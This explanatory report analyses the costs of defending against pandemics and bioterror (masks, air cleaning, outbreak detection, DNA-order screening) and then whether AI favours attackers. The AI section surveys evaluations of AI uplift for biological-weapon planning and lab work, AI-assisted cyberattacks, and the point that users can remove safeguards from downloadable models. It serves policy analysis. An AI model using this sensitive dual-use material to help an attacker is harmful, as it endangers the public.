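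Patel and colleagues also calculate how much protection is enough. Let *P* be the protection factor of a healthy worker's mask, *Q* the factor by which an infected colleague's mask cuts the germs breathed out, and *λ* the number of times an hour that clean air replaces the air in the room. For an extremely contagious disease and a worker in a crowded, high-risk job, they require

*P* × *Q* × *λ* ≥ 100,000

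If everyone wears a half-mask that filters both inhaled and exhaled air by a factor of 200, the masks reduce exposure by a factor of 40,000 and the room needs 2.5 air changes an hour. If infected people go without masks, the factor for exhaled air, *Q*, falls to 1 and the room needs 500 air changes an hour. An airliner has a little over 20 air changes an hour.

The threshold allows the most exposed worker to inhale an average of one infectious dose over the whole outbreak. If doses arrive at random, that worker still has a 63 per cent chance of inhaling at least one, and cutting that chance to 10 per cent would take nearly ten times as much protection. Most workers would be exposed to much less, and few known diseases are so contagious.

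### Cleaning the air

Opening a window dilutes the germs in a room, and a filter removes them. One air change an hour clears about 63 per cent of airborne germs in that hour, and three clear 95 per cent. Patel and colleagues cite tests in which a household fan with filters taped round it, costing roughly $70, cleaned about 1,200 cubic metres of air an hour. They estimate that 10 million such units could supply 2.5 air changes an hour to every vital workplace in the United States.

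Cleaner air alone would not stop a very contagious disease. An early version of *Air safety to combat global catastrophic biorisks*, which was due to be revised, estimated that better ventilation, filters and ultraviolet lamps in most buildings would together cut the spread of a disease like measles by 68 per cent. Someone with measles infects about 15 others where nobody is immune. A 68 per cent cut would reduce that to about five, so the outbreak would keep growing.

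Ultraviolet light kills germs but can also burn skin and eyes. Far-ultraviolet light, with wavelengths of 200 to 230 nanometres, seems much safer because proteins in tears and the outer layer of skin absorb it before it reaches living cells. Esvelt reports that a dose of 1–2 millijoules per square centimetre kills about 90 per cent of germs. The stricter of two international safety limits allows 23 millijoules per square centimetre a day. Lamps delivering that dose evenly over eight hours would kill 90 per cent of germs in 20 to 40 minutes, which is about as effective as three to seven air changes an hour. At the looser limit, 478 millijoules for skin, they would take a minute or two.

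In 2022 the lamps cost $10,000–20,000 a year for every 100 square metres. Patel and colleagues allow 100 square metres per vital worker, so lamps for all 16 million workers would have cost $160–320 billion a year, compared with $1 billion at most to buy the fan units. Esvelt hoped that light-emitting diodes would be far cheaper, but they would first have to become at least 50 times as efficient.

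Killing germs in a laboratory is also easier than preventing illness. A trial in four Australian care homes, published in *JAMA Internal Medicine* in 2025, put germicidal ultraviolet lamps in shared areas. In the main comparison, there were about 9 per cent fewer respiratory infections with the lamps, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Residents also meet in rooms without lamps, so the result is weak evidence of what lamps in every room would do.

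### Finding an outbreak in sewage

A disease that causes no symptoms for weeks could infect millions of people before any doctor noticed. To find one, laboratories can sequence all the genetic material in waste water from airports and aircraft, without looking for any particular germ, and search for sequences that become more common at an exponential rate.

Esvelt estimated that covering all 328 ports of entry to the United States would cost less than $1 billion a year, and that a basic network at the world's busiest airports might cost tens of millions. Patel and colleagues propose sampling ten large airports and collecting nasal swabs from 10,000 volunteers. *The four pillars* sets the goal of detecting a disease when one person in 1,000 has had it. If cases double every three days, this is about 27 days before half the population has had it.

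A month is long enough to hand out masks, though not to make a vaccine. Acting a month sooner also makes an outbreak far easier to contain. In the RAND scenario, there are about 1/400 as many infections to deal with if the response starts 30 days earlier.

The benefit of sequencing depends on the disease. *Strategies to Improve Detection of Novel Pandemic Pathogens* (Demarsh, Nascimento de Lima and colleagues, 2026) compared environmental sampling with wearable sensors and monitoring for unusual symptoms. Environmental sampling was fastest overall, but it lost its advantage when the disease was highly transmissible. Sequencing is therefore most useful against a disease that spreads slowly and without obvious symptoms, and least useful against a fast-spreading one, for which masks are most urgent.

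### A stockpile compared with a pandemic, and with an attack

Patel and colleagues estimate that 16 million half-masks would cost $800 million if the government wants them within a year, or $400 million if it buys more slowly. The air cleaners would cost $1 billion or $500 million, respectively. These estimates exclude storage and replacement. If the government paid the higher prices, $1.8 billion in all, and replaced everything every five years, it would spend an average of $360 million a year. Another $140 million a year for warehouses, fitting and delivery would bring the annual total to $500 million.

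CEPI puts the output lost to COVID-19 at $13.8 trillion worldwide. The United States produces about a quarter of the world's output, so a similar pandemic might cost it $3.5 trillion. The Federation of American Scientists quotes a 4 to 11 per cent chance of a pandemic within 20 years, based on history. That is about 0.2 to 0.6 per cent a year, or an average annual loss of $7–20 billion. The stockpile would pay for itself if it prevented between 2.5 and 7 per cent of that loss. If 50 million workers needed protection, it would have to prevent about three times as much. Counting a million American deaths at $10 million each would instead cut the required 2.5 to 7 per cent to roughly a quarter of those figures.

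Masks for essential workers might not prevent even 7 per cent of the loss in a pandemic like COVID-19, in which these workers mostly stayed on the job and much of the damage came from everyone else staying at home. The argument for masks is much stronger for a disease so deadly that power-station staff would refuse to come to work, but nobody can estimate the chance of such a disease from history.

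The cost of protection looks quite different when compared with the attacker's spending. Suppose preparing an attack with one airborne disease costs a group $20 million, and each further disease costs the same.

| | One disease | Ten diseases |
|---|---|---|
| Attackers' cost | $20 million | $200 million |
| Developing a vaccine for each | $300–400 million | $3–4 billion |
| Masks and air cleaners | $1.8 billion | $1.8 billion |
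| Cost-exchange ratio, vaccines | 15–20 | 15–20 |
| Cost-exchange ratio, masks and air cleaners | 90 | 9 |

A vaccine seems far more cost-effective than masks against one disease, but it is useless against a second, while the same masks still work at no extra cost until they wear out. The marginal cost-exchange ratio is 15 to 20 for vaccines and close to zero for masks.

A government deciding whether to buy the stockpile should compare its cost with the losses it would prevent, as the buyer of Schelling's nylon vest does. The attacker's costs matter only for judging whether an enemy could cheaply make the stockpile worthless. Adding more airborne diseases would not do that, but attacking something other than people's lungs might.

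### Refusing to sell dangerous DNA

A defender can also make attacks more expensive by denying attackers what they need. Companies sell DNA made to order, mostly to ordinary laboratories. Many of these companies compare each order with the genomes of dangerous germs and check who the customer is. Esvelt estimates that secure screening of every order in the world could cut unauthorised access more than 100-fold.

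The main cost of screening DNA orders is the time experts spend investigating false alarms. Esvelt co-founded SecureDNA, a non-profit project to screen orders automatically and free of charge, so he has an interest in the method, though not an obvious financial one. In 2022 the companies in the industry's voluntary screening group had about 80 per cent of the market. Others probably did not screen, and nobody regularly checked that the members did. Machines that let laboratories make their own DNA could widen the gap unless they too have to screen. Screening also can't do much to stop a government, or a scientist who already works with the germ, as the FBI believes the sender of the anthrax letters did.

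Governments have been slow to close these gaps. A 2024 United States policy required federally funded researchers to buy only from suppliers that screen orders. In May 2025 President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace it within 90 days, but they missed the deadline. British guidance, issued in October 2024, is voluntary. The European Commission proposed binding rules in December 2025, but the European Parliament and member governments must still approve them.

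Esvelt also wants a treaty against experiments that identify which viruses could cause a pandemic, to keep that information from attackers. He says this would hardly slow useful science. But CEPI attributes the speed of the Bundibugyo response partly to years of research on related viruses, so the treaty would have to distinguish carefully between that kind of research and the experiments it prohibits.

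### Will people wear the masks, and will anyone replace them?

Patel and colleagues assume that everyone complies, that the government acts at once and that vital workers never stay at home out of fear. They acknowledge that this is optimistic. Some evidence suggests that workers would accept the masks. *The Major Role of Reusable Respirators in Increasing Respiratory Protection* (Walker, Straus and colleagues, 2024) describes a survey of 1,152 American health workers, who preferred reusable respirators to N95s when the risk was high. In a larger survey in 2021, only about half did, and the most common complaint was that reusable respirators make it hard to talk.

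Some people, such as those with beards, cannot get a good seal. Walker and colleagues cite a recommendation that a tenth of the stockpile be powered respirators, alongside 58 million half-masks. At $25–50 each, the half-masks would cost $1.5–2.9 billion. The 6 million or so powered respirators would cost about $4–16 billion at the prices in the table, so protecting the last tenth of the workforce could cost more than protecting the rest.

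Masks also expire, with filters lasting two to five years in storage and facepieces five to ten. After COVID-19, many American states began throwing out stocks they had bought in 2020, because storage costs money every year and the benefit is invisible until the next emergency. The federal government, however, bought about 2.7 million reusable respirators in 2023 and 2024, one for every six of the vital workers in the RAND study. Monitoring is also fragile. GloPID-R (2025), a network of research funders, notes that the secretariat for the 100 Days Mission is due to close in March 2027.

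For a poorer country, masks may be the easier part of the plan. If a tenth of the population needs one, the cost is $2.50 per inhabitant at $25 a mask, or 50 cents at the $5 that some manufacturers quote. But everyone else must stay at home and have food delivered, and a family that buys each day's meals with that day's earnings cannot do this for four months. Even during the Bundibugyo outbreak, donors had paid out only $333 million of the $518 million that African and international health agencies had requested.

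None of this equipment protects crops or livestock. *The four pillars* sets aside attacks on them because its author expects nearly all the catastrophic risk to come from germs that infect people. An attacker who wanted only to do economic damage might still target them. In 2001 an accidental outbreak of foot-and-mouth disease, which rarely infects people, led Britain to slaughter more than 6 million animals and cost the country about £8 billion. Farmers have vaccines, quarantine and culling, but the vaccines are again specific to the disease.

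### Mirror-image bacteria

Many molecules in living things could exist in two mirror-image forms, like left and right hands, but life on Earth uses only one form of each. A mirror bacterium would be built from the opposite forms. In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in the journal *Science* that the immune systems of people, animals and plants might fail to recognise such an organism, and that it might spread through the environment with few natural enemies. Nobody had made one, and the scientists thought doing so would take at least ten years.

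Cheap masks would be much less useful here. The combined protection factor of 40,000 in the RAND calculation assumes that infected people wear masks too. When the source is contaminated soil and dust, the factor would fall to 200 for anyone working outdoors. People would also need clean rooms in which to eat and sleep. According to *The four pillars*, Finland and Switzerland have shelters for all their citizens that could keep out germs, but these would hold only about 0.2 per cent of the world's population. For a disease of this kind, Patel and colleagues recommend only building and testing prototypes of shelters and suits, not stockpiling them.

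Not making the bacteria would be far cheaper. The scientists recommended that nobody try to create them and that funders refuse to pay for such work. This approach is more likely to succeed than a ban on a known disease, because the bacteria have no natural source and there are no samples to steal.

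## Does the argument apply to artificial intelligence?

The easiest defence against mirror-image bacteria is not to make them, and some writers want similar restraint over parts of artificial intelligence (AI). *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that AI is often offence-dominant because it helps people who want to spread disease or shut down power and water systems more than it helps people trying to stop them. Both kinds of attack aim to do damage rather than take territory.

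The argument is strongest for contagious diseases and old industrial equipment. It is weak for software that updates itself, and it does not show that AI as a whole favours the attacker.

### What to spread and what to restrict

AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Scale AI founder Alexandr Wang point out that a new disease can spread long before anyone has a cure, and that many viruses still have none. Power and water systems have "patch lag", which means that known flaws in their software go unrepaired for years or even decades. An attacker needs only one of these flaws, so the defender has to deal with all of them.

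They conclude from this that people should spread defence-dominant technology widely and restrict offence-dominant technology that could cause a catastrophe. For AI, they propose that governments track advanced chips and that companies guard their models against theft and block dangerous requests, much as DNA suppliers screen orders.

The rule leaves out technology that favours the attacker without threatening catastrophe, such as AI that writes convincing fraudulent emails. Spreading defensive technology is also not always safe. Hendrycks and colleagues themselves count a missile defence that removes an enemy's ability to retaliate as one of the "superweapons" AI might produce. Jervis's argument about nuclear weapons implies that such a defence could make its owner more willing to attack.

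They also describe Aum Shinrikyo as a group with limited expertise that could have done far more harm with AI. But Aum's biological attacks failed partly because its leaders managed the work badly, and better technical advice might not have fixed that.

### The case for wide access

According to Hendrycks and colleagues, their opponents want no restrictions on AI developers, chips or models, and justify this by calling AI defence-dominant. Several advocates of wide access make more specific arguments.

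Mark Zuckerberg, whose company Meta had published several of its models for anyone to download, argued in 2024 that governments and large institutions have far more computing power than most criminals, so they can keep criminals in check if everyone has models of similar quality. The security expert Bruce Schneier argued in 2018 that computer defence was losing partly because it depended on slow human work, so automation should help defenders more than attackers. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argued in 2025 that restrictions are hard to enforce and make everyone depend on a few companies. They would rather strengthen the systems that attackers target.

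Zuckerberg's argument works best where the side that searches more wins, as in Garfinkel and Dafoe's model of software flaws. It is much weaker for disease, because most of the wait for a vaccine comes from trials and manufacturing, and extra computing power would shorten those much less than it would shorten the design stage.

Releasing an AI model too freely is harder to correct than restricting it too much. A company can release a restricted model later, but it cannot recall one that people have already downloaded, and users can remove the safeguards from such models. However, restricting a model may deprive defenders of months they could have spent repairing flaws. Some developers have therefore limited certain computer security and biology products to organisations they have checked.

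### How much does AI help a novice?

Researchers use the word "uplift" for how much better people perform with AI and the internet than with the internet alone. The second *International AI Safety Report*, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), reports that OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94 per cent of experts at troubleshooting virology procedures. But it describes the evidence of uplift in practice as mixed.

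*A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) compares studies of the uplift that AI models give people. The strongest positive result it cites comes from the AI company Anthropic's own assessment of its model Claude Opus 4, in which participants planned how to acquire a biological weapon but did no laboratory work. The uplift was 2.53 times for Opus 4 and 1.70 times for a smaller model. Anthropic could not rule out that Opus 4 had reached the company's threshold for dangerous ability, so it released the model with extra safeguards.

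Two larger studies followed in February 2026. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices difficult biology problems to solve on a computer. Novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those without, and beat experts on three of the four tests that had expert scores. The AI models often did better alone than when novices used them.

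Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested 153 novices in a real laboratory over eight weeks, using tasks that were a safe stand-in for the work of producing a virus. Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core tasks, compared with five of the 76 who had only the internet. Both groups found YouTube more helpful than any single AI model.

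| Task | Result with AI, relative to internet only | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| Problems on a computer | 4.16 | 2.63–6.87 |
| All core laboratory tasks | 0.79 | 0.24–2.62 |
| A typical laboratory task (estimated) | 1.42 | 0.74–2.62 |

So few people finished the core tasks that the result is consistent with AI having seriously hindered them or helped them considerably. The estimate of AI's effect on a typical task uses more of the data, including the finding that 69 per cent of AI users managed to grow cells, compared with 55 per cent of the others. It suggests a modest benefit, but Hong and colleagues devised that analysis after seeing how few people had finished.

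Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, found that bad advice from AI models contributed to the gap between computer and laboratory, a gap that seems to support Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's view that the main obstacle is tacit knowledge. In one task, participants had to choose the right materials before doing any practical work. The original analysis counted 56 people in the AI group as having chosen correctly, of whom only 12 (21 per cent) succeeded, so practical skill looked like the problem. But the laboratory notebooks showed that only 29 had used the right materials and method, which makes the success rate 41 per cent. The AI models of mid-2025 had often given wrong advice, and those of 2026 no longer make the same mistakes.

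The 41 per cent may be too high for novices in general, because people who spotted the right materials despite bad advice may have been more capable than the rest. Still, the trial probably understates what newer models can do. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI, notes that studies this thorough often take longer than the time between commercial releases. Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, warn against relying on inexperience as a safeguard at all. People with some university training may also gain more than novices, according to *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), because they can ask better questions and judge the answers.

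Uplift from AI lowers the attacker's cost per success. If groups spend $20 million each and one in ten succeeds, a success costs $200 million on average. If AI multiplied the success rate by 1.42, the average cost would fall to about $141 million. If the uplift seen on computer problems carried over to the whole project, the cost would fall to $48 million.

The danger to the public need not rise in proportion to laboratory skill. Forecasters surveyed for the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* thought that if a future trial found a fivefold uplift in skill, the chance of a human-caused outbreak would be about twice as high. An attacker needs more than skill, and most people with the skill don't want to attack anyone.

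### Flaws found and flaws repaired

In software, the evidence from 2026 is mixed. AI has made it much easier to find flaws, which helps whichever side acts on them first. In a competition run by the US military's research agency, one AI system had already found 77 per cent of the flaws the organisers had planted, as well as some that nobody had planted. In October 2026 the developers of the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs many of the world's servers, repaired more than 1,000 flaws. *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reports that Richard Horne, head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, gave that figure on 3 November, and that officials said attacks had not yet risen to match.

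Three weeks later the NCSC said it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September (Martin, *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*, 2026). Attackers were combining widely available hacking tools with cheap AI models that anyone can download, or with illicitly resold access to other models. This made attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent. But none of the weaknesses they exploited were new, and the tools only did things a typical attacker could already do.

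Cheaper attacks can make a weapon offence-dominant without making the defence less worthwhile. If an attack costs $10,000 and stopping it costs $5,000, the cost-exchange ratio is 0.5. If AI cuts the price of the attack to $1,000, the ratio becomes 5. A company that would lose $200,000 should pay the $5,000 in either case, and has more reason to do so when attacks are cheaper because more criminals can afford to attack it.

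The attacks may not stay familiar for long. On 1 December the NCSC published *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (NCSC, 2026). KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026) reports that two AI models had just solved the hardest hacking exercise built by Britain's AI Security Institute, even though it contained no deliberately planted flaw. The NCSC advised organisations to connect less equipment to the internet and to install security updates within hours.

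### Why a repair can arrive too late

After a software flaw is found, someone has to write a repair, or patch, and check that it works. Then everyone who uses the software has to install it. AI speeds up the search for flaws and helps with writing patches, but it helps much less with installing them. A published patch also shows attackers that a flaw exists, so anyone who has not installed it may be in more danger than before.

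Suppose attackers need 30 days after a patch appears to build an attack on the flaw it fixes, and a hospital needs 40 days to test and install the patch. The hospital is then exposed for 10 days. If AI cuts the attackers' time to two days and the hospital gets no faster, it is exposed for 38 days. A web browser that updates itself in three days would be exposed to the same attackers for one day.

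The time available to defenders was shrinking before AI could have had much effect. According to the security company Mandiant, the average time between a patch's release and exploitation fell from 63 days for flaws exploited in 2018 and 2019 to five days for those exploited in 2023.

Some equipment never receives software patches. Hendrycks and colleagues list the usual reasons: a water plant cannot stop its pumps for an update, the company that wrote the software has closed, or other machines work only with the old version. For such a plant, repairing a flaw may mean paying to replace the equipment. In *Cyber chief* (2026), the NCSC blames years of buying "tech on the cheap" for leaving British organisations exposed.

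Defenders also have to be more careful with AI than attackers do. A criminal loses little if an AI tool crashes the victim's computers, but a hospital could lose its patient records if its own tool failed. Bengio and colleagues note that AI security tools are hard to adopt where reliability is essential, because there are no standard ways to check their quality. David Chismon, a senior NCSC official, expects this imbalance to help attackers, according to Martin's *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (2026). He cites a saying by the security researcher Halvar Flake that attackers' problems are technical while defenders' are political.

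### Which conditions for costly defence hold?

The conditions that make missile defence expensive apply only in part to biology and software.

| Condition | Biological attack | Attack on software |
|---|---|---|
| Many places to guard | Yes | Yes |
| One leak is too many | For a deadly contagious disease | For a few systems, such as a power grid |
| Harm spreads by itself | Contagious diseases only | Worms only |
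| Countermeasure is slower than the attack | Vaccines, but not stockpiled masks | Old equipment, but rarely self-updating software |
| Attacker can stay hidden | Often | Often |
| Each extra weapon needs another interceptor | No | No |

The last row shows the main difference from missiles. A company that has written a patch can send it to a million more computers for almost nothing, and a mask protects its wearer no matter how many germs of the same kind an attacker produces.

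By explaining laboratory work to more people, AI mainly adds to the number of possible attackers. This does not make a disease more contagious, and a stockpile of masks does not have to grow in proportion to the number of attackers. Using AI to design new diseases would be a different problem, because a new human virus could evade existing vaccines, though masks would still work against it if it spread through the air. Researchers have already used an AI model to design a heavily modified virus, although it infects only bacteria.

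Hendrycks and colleagues also cite the Strategic Defense Initiative as evidence that no amount of government spending can make some defences work. That programme faced a superpower that could afford thousands more missiles and needed only a few to get through. A criminal gang attacking a company with well-maintained systems is in a much weaker position.

### Is an AI project easier to sabotage than to protect?

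Hendrycks and colleagues apply the same reasoning to conflict between great powers. If one country came close to building AI far more capable than people, its rivals might fear that it would dominate them or lose control of the system, and could sabotage the project. They argue that the threat of sabotage already deters such attempts, and call this deterrence Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after nuclear mutual assured destruction.

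The cost comparison is central to their argument. They say nobody can currently defend an above-ground data centre against hypersonic missiles. Building one underground would take three to five times as long and cost several hundred billion dollars in total, and spies and hackers could still get in. They want states to agree not to fortify their data centres, much as the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty kept the superpowers' cities vulnerable.

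Critics doubt that sabotage would be so easy to use. Jason Ross Arnold, a political scientist, argued in 2025 that rivals might not know when to act, because a software breakthrough may leave nothing for satellites to detect. The forecaster Peter Wildeford questioned whether sabotage would stop a project for long. A trained model is easy to copy, so a developer can keep copies in several places, and an attacker would have to destroy or corrupt them all. This resembles the problem of destroying every missile in a second-strike force. Large collections of chips are much harder to hide or replace, so the claim is more convincing for data centres than for models.

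The price of the sabotage also excludes the victim's response. A missile that destroys a data centre may cost a few million dollars, but firing it at a nuclear power could start a war. Even if sabotage is cheap and retaliation unlikely, the result may not be stable, because a government that expects its rival's project to become harder to stop has a reason to attack early, on weak evidence.

### Does AI have a single balance?

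Many of these disagreements arise because the term "AI" is too broad. The same model may help a criminal find a software flaw and help a company repair it. AI can guide both an attacking drone and the drone sent to intercept it. Corsi, Kilian and Mallah (2024), in *Considerations Influencing Offense-Defense Dynamics From Artificial Intelligence*, argue that a system can favour attack in one area and defence in another, depending on factors such as who can use it, how easily they can modify it and what safeguards it has. They still think attack is often easier, because exploiting a weakness takes less coordination than protecting a whole society.

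Even computer security alone may be too broad a category to have a single offence-defence balance. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (Lohn, 2025) collects nine arguments that it favours attackers and nine that it favours defenders, and considers how AI might change each. For example, attackers choose when to strike, but defenders design their own networks and can monitor them. Lohn found that AI would strengthen some of these advantages and weaken others, with no single answer overall. Estimates of what an attack costs differ by a factor of a million, so an average cost-exchange ratio would mean very little. He also notes that computer attacks played a fairly limited part in Russia's invasion of Ukraine, which suggests that they are less useful for taking territory than many people expected.

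Lohn proposes asking how technology and policy can move the balance towards defence, whichever side has the advantage now. This is more practical than the rule about restricting or spreading, because it doesn't require deciding whether AI as a whole favours attack or defence. Governments could pay to replace old equipment in water plants, set quality standards for AI security tools and give the people who maintain important software early access to new models. In October 2026 Britain announced a laboratory that will use AI to strengthen its defences against biological threats, with up to £300 million in government funding and company commitments, according to the Cabinet Office's *Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab* (2026).

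Lohn's question still leaves the hardest decision, which is whether to publish a powerful model for anyone to download. Publishing it gives everyone all of its abilities at once, including those that help with disease and with repairing software. Developers can try to separate these abilities by leaving information about dangerous germs out of the training data. Bengio and colleagues caution that nobody has thoroughly tested many such safeguards.
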